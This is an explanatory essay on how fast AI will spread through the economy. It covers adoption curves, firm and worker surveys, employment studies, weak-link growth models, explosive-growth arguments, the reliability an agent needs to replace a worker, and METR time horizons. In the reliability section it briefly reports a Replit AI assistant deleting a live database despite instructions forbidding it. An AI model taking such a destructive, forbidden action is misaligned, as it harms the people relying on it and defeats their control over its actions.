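The journalist Derek Thompson (2026) asked in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* whether AI is a normal technology. By Kapoor and Narayanan's account, he agreed with them about jobs, because growth was average and unemployment was below 5 percent, but not about dangers such as cyberattacks. In May 2026 they replied in their newsletter that the two arguments are separate. Slow diffusion delays the effect on jobs, but attackers can use AI without waiting for organisations to adopt it. For misuse, they rely instead on society's ability to strengthen its defences, though they accepted that adversaries can match the most advanced AI within months. Harm could therefore come quickly even if they are right that economic change will be slow.

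Narayanan was still arguing for this view in October 2026, in *Intelligence Isn't Power*, an episode of The Ezra Klein Show. The show introduced his position as the belief that AI is similar enough to earlier revolutionary technologies that their history can serve as a road map.

### Which premises evidence could refute

Some of the premises cannot be tested against evidence. Whether "superintelligence" is a coherent idea depends on its definition, and whether governments should treat AI as a tool depends partly on values. No observation could refute the bare claim that a chain of events connects capability to impact, because the claim would hold whether the chain took two years or fifty. The claims about how long the chain takes, and why, are easier to test.

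Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI must learn consequential work through slow deployment would be wrong if a system trained on simulations and written records did such work reliably from its first weeks in unfamiliar organisations. Success at programming alone would not refute the claim, because they already accept that AI can learn quickly where tasks are easy to simulate. A system that learned a firm's unwritten practices as quickly as a new employee would be much stronger evidence against it.

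Forecasting offers a cleaner test. Organisers could give the same questions and data to an AI working alone and to trained human teams with simple tools. Clear, repeated wins by the AI would refute the prediction. If people working with the AI did no better than the AI alone, comparing it with "people using AI" would also stop being useful, as happened in chess.

The most important premise for judging the rapid scenarios is that better AI cannot remove limits external to it. One test would be to track how long a slow procedure, such as a hospital's approval of new software, takes over several generations of AI while the rules stay the same. Narayanan and Kapoor's view implies that the approval time would barely change. If it fell from two years to two months because AI prepared the evidence and answered the reviewers' questions, better AI would have largely removed an external limit.

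## Estimating how long adoption takes

Anyone who says that adoption is slow has a number of years in mind, and the usual way to estimate it is to fit a logistic curve. This S-shaped curve climbs slowly while a technology is new, fastest when half of its eventual users have it, and slowly again when only the holdouts are left:

*share using the technology = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))*

L is the ceiling, the share of people or firms that will ever use the technology, t₀ is the date when use reaches half of that ceiling, and k is the growth rate. At 10 percent of the ceiling, nine eventual users have yet to adopt for each one who has, and at 90 percent the ratio is reversed. The curve takes ln 9 ÷ k years to climb from 10 percent to the midpoint and the same time again to reach 90 percent, for a total of 2 × ln 9 ÷ k years, or about 4.39 ÷ k.

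Greene, Gidden and colleagues (2026), in *Drivers of technology diffusion speed in countries*, fitted such curves to 1,750 national histories of 112 technologies. The median growth rate was 0.16 a year, which means adoption took 27.5 years to rise from 10 to 90 percent. Newer technologies spread faster, with the typical time falling from 44 years for the oldest technology in the data (1743) to 7.2 years for the newest (2011). Small, cheap and standardised products also spread faster than complex or customised ones. A chatbot is more like the standardised products, while an AI system that a bank has to connect to its own records is more like the complex or customised ones. But no combination of characteristics they tested explained more than 32 percent of the variation in speed, so these histories support a wide range for AI rather than a single figure.

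For example, in FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, a data series on the website of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, the share of employed American adults who used generative AI for their jobs rose from 33.3 percent in the third quarter of 2024 to 45.2 percent in the second quarter of 2026. The ratio of users to non-users therefore rose from 0.499 to 0.825 in 1.75 years. If everyone will eventually use it, the growth rate is the change in the natural logarithm of that ratio divided by the time, or about 0.29 a year. At that rate, going from 10 to 90 percent adoption would take 4.39 divided by 0.29, or about 15 years, and adoption would reach 90 percent in late 2034.

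That answer is sensitive to the assumptions behind it. If only 60 percent of workers will ever use generative AI, the same data give under nine years. If we start one quarter later, when the survey recorded a dip to 31 percent, we get about 11 years. Run backwards, the original curve puts 10 percent adoption in 2019, three years before ChatGPT existed. Use must have grown much faster at first than it does now, so a single logistic curve doesn't describe it well. Tankwa (2026), in *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions*, warns against this kind of overconfident fitting when a technology is young. The calculation is still useful for checking claims, because someone who expects nearly all workers to use AI by 2028 has to explain why growth will speed up.

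### Why factories waited for the electric motor

The number of users can also reach its maximum long before the economic benefit arrives. The economic historian Paul David made this point about electricity in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), when economists were wondering why computers had done so little for productivity. According to History News Network's account of his argument, New York and London had generating stations by 1881, but an observer in 1900 would have found little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient.

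The reason was the layout of the factories. A steam-powered factory had one huge engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts, so owners stacked the work on several floors around it. When they first bought electricity, many replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor, because they could then arrange the machines to suit the flow of work. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) dates the whole shift to between 1880 and 1930, and finds that saving energy mattered less than getting more output from the same workers and equipment.

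Much of the delay came from the long life of factory buildings, since it did not pay owners to scrap old factories that still worked. Few offices face a similar constraint. An insurer can change how it handles claims without rebuilding its offices, and its staff already have computers and internet connections. The forty-year figure therefore should not be applied directly to offices, but old software, written procedures and staff trained to use them can still slow an insurer down.

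Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson's *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021) explains why such a period can look worse in the statistics than it is. A broadly useful technology requires investment in things that national accounts measure poorly, such as new procedures and skills. Suppose a firm of 100 people takes ten of them off their normal work for a year to redesign its procedures around AI. The statistics show 100 people producing what 90 used to, so measured productivity falls by 10 percent, although the firm has built something valuable. When the ten return and the new procedures raise output, the statistics overstate the improvement because the redesign was not counted as an investment. Measured productivity therefore dips and then climbs, forming a J shape when plotted over time.

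Correcting for this made a large difference for computers. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors estimated that American productivity, measured as output per unit of labour and capital combined, was 15.9 percent higher at the end of 2017 than official figures showed. For AI, the 2018 working-paper version of *The Productivity J-Curve* found effects that were "small but growing". Because of the J-curve, flat productivity figures are only weak evidence that AI won't raise productivity, but they aren't evidence that it will, since firms wasting money on a technology would produce the same early dip.

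### Counting users and counting hours

The number of people who use AI is a poor measure of how much work it does. In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) surveyed about 5,000 Americans aged 18 to 64 in August 2024. They found that 39.4 percent used generative AI, many of them only occasionally, and estimated that it assisted 0.5 to 3.5 percent of all work hours. If AI made people 25 percent more productive during those hours, the median gain in five experiments, labour productivity would rise by 0.125 to 0.875 percent.

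The claim that generative AI spread faster than the personal computer comes from the same survey. About 39.5 percent of adults had adopted generative AI after two years, while 20 percent had adopted PCs after three. Narayanan and Kapoor object that PCs were expensive and that the comparison ignores how much people used each technology. The lead also came from use at home, since Bick and his colleagues found similar adoption rates at work.

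Both measures have risen since. By 2025, according to Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025), in *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*, 54.6 percent of adults used generative AI. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, a figure that counts someone who asks for one recipe the same as a programmer who runs agents all day. For intensity, the best recent figures are in FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, which draws on later rounds of the same survey. Between the third quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the share of workers who had used generative AI for work in the past week rose from 28.2 to 39.2 percent. Over roughly the same period, the share of work hours that it assisted rose from 4.1 to 6.3 percent, and the share that workers said it saved them rose from 1.6 to 2.2 percent. (The new series starts above the 2024 paper's range, so its figures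 are best compared only with each other.)

To forecast economic effects, it is better to fit the curve to the share of work hours that AI assists than to the share of people who use it. With a ceiling of 100 percent, the growth rate for hours is about 0.26 a year, close to the rate for users, but hours start from a much lower level. On that path, AI would assist half of all work hours in about 2036, which is still far from doing that work itself.

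Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, showed workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which ones they did and which of those they used AI for. In two-fifths of tasks, more than 20 percent of the people doing the task used AI, but no task had more than 70 percent using it. The economists call this adoption "widespread but shallow". People with more experience of AI used it for more of their tasks, which suggests that use will deepen even if the number of users levels off.

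### Why surveys of firms disagree

Estimates of how many firms use AI range from a quarter to nearly nine in ten. The U.S. Census Bureau surveys a representative sample of American employers every two weeks. Its results, compiled by the consultancy Kent Applied in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, show the share using AI rising from 17.3 percent in mid-November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares the Census survey with two other estimates that are much higher, one from the consultancy McKinsey and one based on payments through the spending platform Ramp. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries for *Firm Data on AI* and also found a high figure.

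| Survey | What counts as adoption | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, from Kent Applied | A US employer used AI in any part of the business in the past two weeks | 24.6%, October 2026 |
| Ramp, from Benaich | A US business in Ramp's sample paid for an AI product that month | 55.9%, September 2026 |
| Yotzov and colleagues | An executive says the firm actively uses AI | 69%, early 2026 |
| McKinsey, from Benaich | A respondent's organisation regularly uses AI in at least one function | Nearly 90%, mid-2026 |

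The differences come mostly from who answers. Most American firms are tiny, and the Census sample gives a corner shop the same weight as a bank, whereas more than a third of McKinsey's respondents work for organisations with over $1 billion in revenue. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of all businesses paid for AI in September, but its figure comes from Ramp, whose customers are not typical. Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (2026) reports that the Census survey's average for firms with at least 250 employees had reached 40.7 percent by October.

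The Census series is the best for judging speed, but only over periods when its question stays the same. In November 2025 the Bureau stopped asking only about AI in "producing goods or services" and began asking about any business function, which raised measured adoption from about 10 percent to about 18. In October 2026 an executive order made the Bureau replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", though this hardly changed the answers. Between those two changes, the growth rate was about 0.5 a year. At that rate, adoption would take roughly nine years to go from 10 to 90 percent if every firm eventually adopts. That is fast by historical standards, but the series again counts firms that barely use AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 57 percent of adopting firms used AI in three or fewer business functions. The executives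 whom Yotzov and his colleagues surveyed used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

### What has happened to jobs

Most firms report that AI has not yet affected their employment. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, cites a Census Bureau survey that asked businesses how AI had changed their total employment over the previous six months. In the winter of 2025–26, 2.3 percent of firms said AI had increased it, 2.0 percent said AI had decreased it, and 95.7 percent reported no change. But only about 18 percent of firms used AI at all, so if only those firms reported a change, about a quarter of them did. The survey also counts firms rather than jobs, so one large employer's layoffs could outweigh many small firms' hiring.

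The strongest evidence of little effect comes from Denmark. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 workers in eleven occupations that chatbots could plausibly affect, including teaching, accounting and software development. They linked the answers to government records of pay and hours, then compared adopters with non-adopters before and after chatbots arrived. They found no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours in any occupation, and could rule out average effects larger than 1 percent. Users reported saving about 3 percent of their time. But the data end in 2024, before AI agents were very useful, and comparing people who already have jobs can miss people who were never hired.

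Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen studied this group in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), using monthly records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13 percent relative to the least exposed after late 2022. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. They compared workers within the same firm in the same month, so a bad year for one company can't explain the result. But it could be explained by a shock that hit junior programmers everywhere, and technology firms did cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. It is also hard to tell which occupations are exposed. Bick and his colleagues found that the usual exposure scores explain between 5 and 53 percent of the differences in how much occupations actually use AI.

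The small overall effects are about what we would expect from the hours data. If AI saves 2.2 percent of work hours, turning all the savings into layoffs would cut only about 2 percent of jobs. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and his colleagues expected AI to reduce employment at their firms by 0.7 percent over the next three years and to raise productivity by 1.4 percent. Their forecasts assume something like today's AI. Stable employment in 2026 is therefore good evidence that little work has been automated yet, but we can't infer much from it about the effects of a system that could do whole jobs.

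### Adoption where mistakes are dangerous

Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where errors do serious harm. In earlier research they listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. Most relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety is a major reason, because it is hard to test a complex model in advance for every situation that will arise.

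Their example is a tool that checks patients' records for signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate when its maker, the hospital records company Epic, tested it. But in 2021, in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong and colleagues compared its alerts with what happened during about 38,000 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. The tool missed two thirds of the sepsis cases and raised alerts in 18 percent of all stays. Doctors would have had to investigate many false alarms to find the few cases it caught.

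The case shows why hospitals should be cautious, but it counts against the claim that they are, because they bought the tool before outsiders had properly checked it. The tool was already in wide use, as the study's title indicates. A bad experience like this probably slows the next purchase, and regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration add further delays.

It also matters which tasks a cautious industry adopts AI for. In the Census figures that Kent Applied compiled, 27.6 percent of health care and social assistance businesses used AI in early October 2026, slightly more than the national average. A clinic that uses AI to draft letters counts as an adopter even if it would never let AI choose a drug.

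### The boldest users

The AI Futures Project replies that Narayanan and Kapoor are looking at the wrong adopters. A hospital's management had to approve a sepsis tool, pay for it and train the staff, whereas a doctor can open ChatGPT without asking anyone. The group cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year. It sees these figures as further support for its view that the most aggressive users set the pace.

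Some independent evidence supports this. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, puts adoption at about 18 percent of firms at the end of 2025 but about 41 percent of workers. Large firms explain part of the gap, because they employ more people and are more likely to adopt AI. In the Census working paper, the firms that used AI accounted for 32 percent of employment. But Bick and his colleagues concluded in 2024 that firm size could not explain the whole gap, and that people were using AI in firms that had not officially adopted it.

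Employers still seem to matter a great deal. In that 2024 survey, 27 percent of workers said that their employer encouraged them to use generative AI. Of these, 83 percent used it, compared with 7 percent of those who reported no encouragement. These figures imply that about four in five people who used AI at work had an employer who encouraged it, so workers who adopt AI without their managers' knowledge seem to be a minority. Some employers may have been endorsing what their staff already did, so encouragement may not have caused the use. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found the same link between encouragement and use within and across countries.

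The two sides also disagree about whether hours of use are the right measure. The AI Futures Project points out that people spend only a few minutes a week on Amazon, and that a government official could get a tariff policy from a chatbot in one session. These examples are reasonable evidence that brief use can have a large influence, but weaker evidence about output or employment. A doctor who asks ChatGPT to check a treatment plan still sees the same patients, and the hospital still needs the doctor. Bold users can speed up adoption by others if their rivals have to copy them or go out of business, but this pressure is much stronger among software firms than among hospitals and government offices.

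### Replacing a whole job

The AI Futures Project's better reply is that AI may need less reorganisation than electricity did. It calls AI "near-trivial to integrate" because a lawyer can consult it much as they would a paralegal. Most current AI does only part of a job, so a firm has to divide up the work, decide who checks the output and change its procedures. An AI that could do the entire job could take over an employee's inbox, instructions and deadlines, and the firm could give it work the way it already does with new employees.

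When factories first adopted electricity, many owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor without reorganising anything else, and for years they gained little, until they redesigned the factory. An AI worker in an unchanged office might likewise be only a modest improvement on the person it replaced. But wages are the largest expense in many offices, whereas power was a small part of a factory's costs, so a firm could save a great deal by replacing staff and changing nothing else. If that is right, employment could fall quickly even though the larger gains in output took much longer.

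Nobody has yet seen how quickly firms would hire such a worker. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted that agents might "join the workforce" in 2025. Newport's *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* describes how they fell short. In one example, ChatGPT Agent spent fourteen minutes failing to choose an option from a drop-down menu. Because these agents worked poorly outside programming, firms' reluctance to use them is little evidence of how they would treat one that worked well. So neither a 15-year curve fitted to chatbot users nor the 27.5-year historical median applies directly to a capable agent. Laws that require a licensed person to sign a prescription or an audit would still apply to it, even if the firm had to change little else.

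## Finding what still limits a partly automated economy

Even if firms adopted a capable AI agent immediately, the economy could still grow slowly, because the tasks that AI cannot do would hold back the ones it can. Economists call such tasks weak links. An early version of the idea, Michael Kremer's O-ring model of 1993, is named after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, a loss that better engines would not have prevented.

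Computers show the same pattern. A desktop machine has about 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s, as the economist Charles Jones points out in an article summarised in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). Its owner's productivity has not risen in proportion, and American income per person has kept growing at about 2 percent a year, as it has since 1870.

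In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2018) apply William Baumol's "cost disease" to AI. As farms and factories become more productive, their share of GDP tends to shrink while the share of slowly improving services grows, so economic growth depends increasingly on those services. AI could likewise shrink the GDP share of the tasks it does well, leaving growth to depend on tasks that are essential and hard to improve.

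### The elasticity of substitution

How much a weak link matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces another. It is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs firms use when the inputs' relative price changes by 1 percent. At an elasticity of 0.5, making one task 10 percent cheaper relative to another leads firms to use only about 5 percent more of it relative to the other. When the elasticity is below 1, no amount of one task can make up for the absence of another.

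The constant-elasticity production function turns this into a formula for output:

*Y = (average of yᵢ^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))*

Y is total output, yᵢ is the amount of task i that gets done, and σ is the elasticity. When σ is 0.5, the exponent inside the brackets is −1, so we average 1/yᵢ over all tasks and divide 1 by the result.

Suppose an economy has ten equally important tasks, with ten workers on each. If ten workers produce one unit of their task, total output is also 1. AI then makes five of the tasks free and unlimited, which reduces 1/yᵢ to zero for each. If the other workers stay put, the average of 1/yᵢ falls to 0.5 and output doubles. If the 50 displaced workers move to the five remaining tasks, each of those gets twice the labour, the average falls to 0.25, and output quadruples. If AI does the same for nine tasks, output rises to 10 times its original level if workers stay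 put and 100 times if everyone moves to the last task.

The results change a great deal with the elasticity:

| Elasticity | Half free, workers stay | Half free, workers move | 90% free, workers stay | 90% free, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 times | 2.7 times | 2.7 times | 27 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 4 times | 10 times | 100 times |
| 0.7 | 5 times | 10 times | 215 times | about 2,150 times |

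This example gives both camps some support. Even unlimited AI on nine-tenths of all tasks leaves output finite, and making the AI better at those tasks adds nothing. If half the tasks were automated over 30 years and workers stayed in their current tasks, output would double, which is growth of only about 2.3 percent a year. But if workers can move, automating nine-tenths of tasks raises output a hundredfold, or 58 percent a year if it happens over ten years. Going from 90 to 95 percent automation then quadruples output, as much as automating the first half did, so slow growth midway through the process is poor evidence about how it will end.

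### Acemoglu's estimate

In 2024 the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add very little to productivity over the following decade. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025), the published version, uses a form of Hulten's theorem, which multiplies the share of tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on them to get the gain to the whole economy. In Fortune (2024), he put the share at about 4.6 percent of tasks in the US economy and the saving at about 14 percent. The product is roughly 0.64 percent, close to the 0.66 percent he reported for the decade, or about 0.06 percent a year.

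The multiplication is reasonable for small changes, so the result depends mostly on the two inputs. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's choices in the same year as his estimate and got a gain of 0.7 percentage points a year, more than ten times as large as his. Acemoglu based his saving on studies of early generative AI tools, before agents were very useful. American workers already report time savings larger than his ten-year gain, though saved time does not always become extra output. His estimate is now mainly of historical interest, as a calculation of what the AI of 2024 might do if it improved little.

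### Weak links in the historical record

Jones and Christopher Tonetti allow for much more capable AI and still find small effects. They set the elasticity at 0.3 and ask what would happen if AI did some tasks with infinite productivity while everything else stayed the same. Software is about 2 percent of the American economy, so unlimited free software would raise GDP by less than 1 percent, or by about 2 percent if the elasticity were 0.5. If AI did all cognitive work, which they value at a third of GDP, they find that output would rise by less than a fifth.

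The assumption that "everything else stayed the same" means that the displaced office workers add nothing elsewhere. If they all took up the remaining jobs instead, and were as good at them as the people already there, the labour available for that work would double and the same formula would give a rise of about 48 percent. That is still modest for such a large change, because the calculation holds the stock of buildings and machines fixed.

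Jones and Tonetti studied American growth since 1950 to see how quickly weak links disappear. They estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Most of the benefit came from automating more tasks, because weak links limit the gains from improving machines at tasks they already do. If the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, the economy would have lost at least 87 percent of its later productivity growth.

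They also simulate two futures in which automation speeds up research, which leads to more automation. In the first, AI continues the historical pattern, and growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. In the second, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry. Growth then approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite around 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income means the model has broken down, since something else would run short first. Jones (2026) summed up the results in a May 2026 talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, by saying growth could explode, "but slowly".

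The weakest part of this work is the measurement of past automation. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far each had been automated in different years. ChatGPT put the automated share for American business at about a third in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. If the true rate of automation was half that estimate, the estimated minimum lead of machines over people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. The historical evidence for weak links is stronger than the evidence for these exact figures. For example, the share of national income paid for computers fell from 4.3 percent in the late 1990s to 3 percent even as computing power multiplied, as it would with an elasticity below 1.

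### People and institutions as the scarce input

The economist Tyler Cowen expects people and institutions to be the weak links. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, Cowen (2025) argues that if AI produced ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the speed of drug approval would become the limit. Government and heavily subsidised industries already make up much of the economy, and he expects them to adopt AI slowly and use it badly.

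Cowen also applies the O-ring model to teams. A basketball team can lose because its opponents keep attacking its worst defender. He argues that people will soon be the worst performers when they work with AI, so much of any further improvement in the AI will be wasted. This argument is persuasive where a person must understand or approve the work, but weaker where AI can replace the whole team. Cowen makes an exception for specialised calculations that need no human collaborator.

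Cowen estimates that AI will add half a percentage point to annual growth, but he calls this "very much a guess". New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026) reports that he still expected growth to rise from about 2 to about 2.5 percent. After 30 years, that would make the economy about 16 percent larger than it would otherwise have been. His main historical evidence is that American growth has stayed near 2 percent through every earlier technology, though he admits he cannot fully explain why. This pattern is a good reason to doubt precise forecasts of much faster growth, but none of those technologies could do most of the work that people do.

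Large parts of the economy could also change dramatically while GDP grows slowly. Coey (2025) makes this point about the cost disease, and argues that AI's effect on productivity in each sector matters more. If AI made legal advice and software almost free, people would be much better off in those respects even if the cost of housing and nursing held down overall growth. AI's harms could also come sooner than its benefits because, as Jones argues, faster growth requires strengthening nearly all of the economy's weak links, whereas an attacker can do great damage by breaking one.

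### When AI workers can multiply

The case for explosive growth begins with AI that can do nearly every job. In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu review the arguments on both sides. They define explosive growth as more than 30 percent a year and give three main reasons to think it possible.

One argument for faster growth is that AI would let an economy build more labour. At present a country can double its machines but cannot quickly double its workers, so each new machine adds less output than the one before. If AI can do the work, output can pay for more machines and more AI workers together, and for research that makes both more productive, which raises output again. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that growth would keep accelerating even if doubling all the machines and AI workers, with no new ideas, raised output by only about 60 percent.

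Their second argument doesn't depend on new ideas. They estimated that enough computing power to match a human brain would cost about $15,000. At that price, an economy that invested a fifth of its output could multiply AI workers fast enough to grow by 30 percent a year. But estimates of the brain's computing power vary widely, and with an estimate ten times higher, explosive growth looked unlikely at 2023 prices. The calculation also leaves out the cost of robots.

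The third argument is that automating 90 percent of tasks would raise output a hundredfold, if the elasticity is 0.5 and workers can move to the remaining tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu consider this the least robust of the three. It assumes unlimited AI labour, but they estimated that all the world's computing hardware could run at most 100 million simulated workers. If the rise took several decades, annual growth might never reach 30 percent. And if people kept a quarter of tasks and the elasticity were about one third, output would rise only eightfold, and they accept that this could prevent explosive growth.

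Erdil and Besiroglu also checked whether other inputs would run out. People have built on only about 1.5 percent of the Earth's habitable land, and the planet receives about a thousand times as much energy from sunlight as people use. So land and energy alone would allow output to grow about a hundredfold, even with no improvement in efficiency. The stock of factories and equipment might be harder to expand, since China's fastest growth was about 15 percent a year, half of what explosive growth requires. Erdil and Besiroglu thought each of these objections unlikely to be decisive, and gave about even odds that widespread automation followed by explosive growth would happen by 2100. Their assessment supports taking explosive growth seriously, but not the dates in *AI 2027*.

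Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is a later model that lets users change many of these assumptions. In it, investment buys chips and research, which allow AI to do more tasks, with more "digital workers" on each one. The extra output pays for further investment. The model always sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks below 1, so weak links limit output in every scenario, and explosive growth has to overcome them.

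*GATE* can also model both extremes of the worked example. By default, displaced workers move freely to the remaining tasks, which the paper calls a relatively aggressive assumption. The alternative, which it calls extremely conservative, is that they never work again. The model ignores AI's effect on general scientific progress, which could make its projected growth too slow, and assumes that developers never run short of training data, which could make its projected automation too fast. It also doesn't distinguish mental from manual tasks, although AI has so far progressed faster at mental ones.

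### Which assumptions decide the result

Both sides rely on similar evidence for the elasticity but interpret it differently. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 for how easily capital replaces labour, and use the same range for tasks. Jones and Tonetti argue that such estimates are an upper limit on the elasticity between tasks, because firms can also automate more tasks when wages rise. The measured figure includes that response, so one task must replace another less easily than capital replaces labour. This is a good reason to prefer a figure below the middle of Erdil and Besiroglu's range, though nobody has measured the elasticity for an economy in which AI does most tasks.

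Growth depends even more on how fast the remaining tasks are automated. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have taken over about 2 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, which would halve them every 35 years. If workers could move to other tasks and the automated tasks were free, growth at that pace would be about 2.9 percent a year with an elasticity of 0.3 and about 4 percent with an elasticity of 0.5. If AI halved the remaining tasks every three years instead, growth would be 39 percent a year even with the lower elasticity. These figures are upper limits because they ignore the cost of chips and machines, but they show that someone can accept Jones and Tonetti's elasticity and still expect explosive growth.

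Jones and Tonetti give examples of work they think will likely need people for decades, such as rewiring an old building or caring for someone with dementia through a confused night. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects AI with general-purpose robots to do such work better than people by about 2030 wherever growth requires it, and therefore expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. Limits such as energy would remain, but once few essential tasks needed people, how easily automated tasks could substitute for human ones would no longer matter much.

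The weak-link argument shows that automating office work alone would fall far short of a rapid-automation scenario, but it does not by itself refute such a scenario. The same formula applies within AI research, where experiments may be the weak link. In the wider economy, a forecaster who expects explosive growth has to explain how AI will take over physical work and why tasks that the law reserves for people won't hold growth back. For example, a rule that a doctor must sign every prescription limits output only if there are too few doctors to keep up, and a government could remove that limit by changing the rule.

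## Setting the reliability an agent needs to replace a worker

An AI agent can charge a tenth of a worker's wage and still lose a firm money, because its mistakes also cost something. The reliability threshold is the success rate above which replacing the worker pays once the firm counts errors on both sides. Finding it takes four figures: the worker's wage for the task (w), the agent's price (a), the share of tasks the worker gets wrong (e) and the average cost of an error (E). The worker's full cost is w + eE, and the full cost of an agent that succeeds with probability p is a + (1 − p)E. The two are equal when

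*p = 1 − e − (w − a) / E*

Suppose a task costs $50 in wages, an agent can do it for $5, and a worker gets it wrong 1 percent of the time. If an error costs $1,000, the worker's average cost per task is $60 including errors, and the agent needs a success rate of 94.5 percent to match it. If an error costs $10,000, the agent needs 98.55 percent.

Making the agent cheaper barely lowers the reliability it needs. If each error costs $1,000, even a free agent would have to succeed 94 percent of the time. As errors become more expensive, this threshold rises towards the worker's 99 percent but never passes it, so an agent that costs less than the worker does not have to be more reliable than the worker.

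That last point assumes the agent's mistakes are no worse than a person's. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) mentions an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. If the agent's average error costs $2,000 and the worker's costs $1,000, the threshold rises from 94.5 to 97.25 percent.

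### Adding a human reviewer

Few firms would let a new agent work unchecked. Suppose a reviewer spends $10 worth of time on each piece of the agent's work, catches nine errors in ten, raises no false alarms and sends the failures to the worker to redo. The agent then needs a much lower success rate:

| Cost of an error | Threshold for the agent alone | Threshold with a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 54% | 36% |
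| $1,000 | 94.5% | 70.8% |
| $10,000 | 98.55% | 88.1% |
| $100,000 | 98.96% | 90.5% |

An agent whose work is reviewed by a person can still displace a lot of labour. If the agent succeeds 80 percent of the time, the firm pays $10 per task for the review and an average of $9 for redoing failed work, so it spends $19 on human time instead of $50.

The saving depends on how easy the work is to check. If the reviewer catches only half of the errors, the threshold at $1,000 an error rises back to 91.5 percent. If checking takes as long as doing the task, so that a review costs $50, the threshold is 96.8 percent, higher than the 94.5 percent for an agent working alone. Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI at work, observes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) that the weaknesses of the newest models are no longer simple errors or hallucinations, which makes them harder to describe. These weaknesses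 may well be harder for a reviewer to spot too.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating ordinary computer programs. In the example where each error costs $1,000, that score would be just high enough with a reviewer but far too low without one.

### What a 27-hour time horizon measures

A forecaster also needs to know how success rates are changing, and the most widely used measure is METR's time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) calculates it by fitting a curve for each agent that relates its success rate to the time skilled people needed for the same tasks. The 50 percent horizon is the human task time at which the curve crosses 50 percent. It measures task difficulty rather than the agent's working time, since agents are usually several times faster than people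 on the tasks they complete.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest figures. The best public models have reached a 50 percent horizon of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The horizon is now doubling about every 3.6 months.

The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours on its older tasks, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because few of those tasks were long enough to test the model properly. ErnestScribbler, a LessWrong contributor, reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) and found that allowing for uncertainty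 in how long the tasks take people changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent. But a systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured horizon of 27 hours could be anywhere from 12 to 62.

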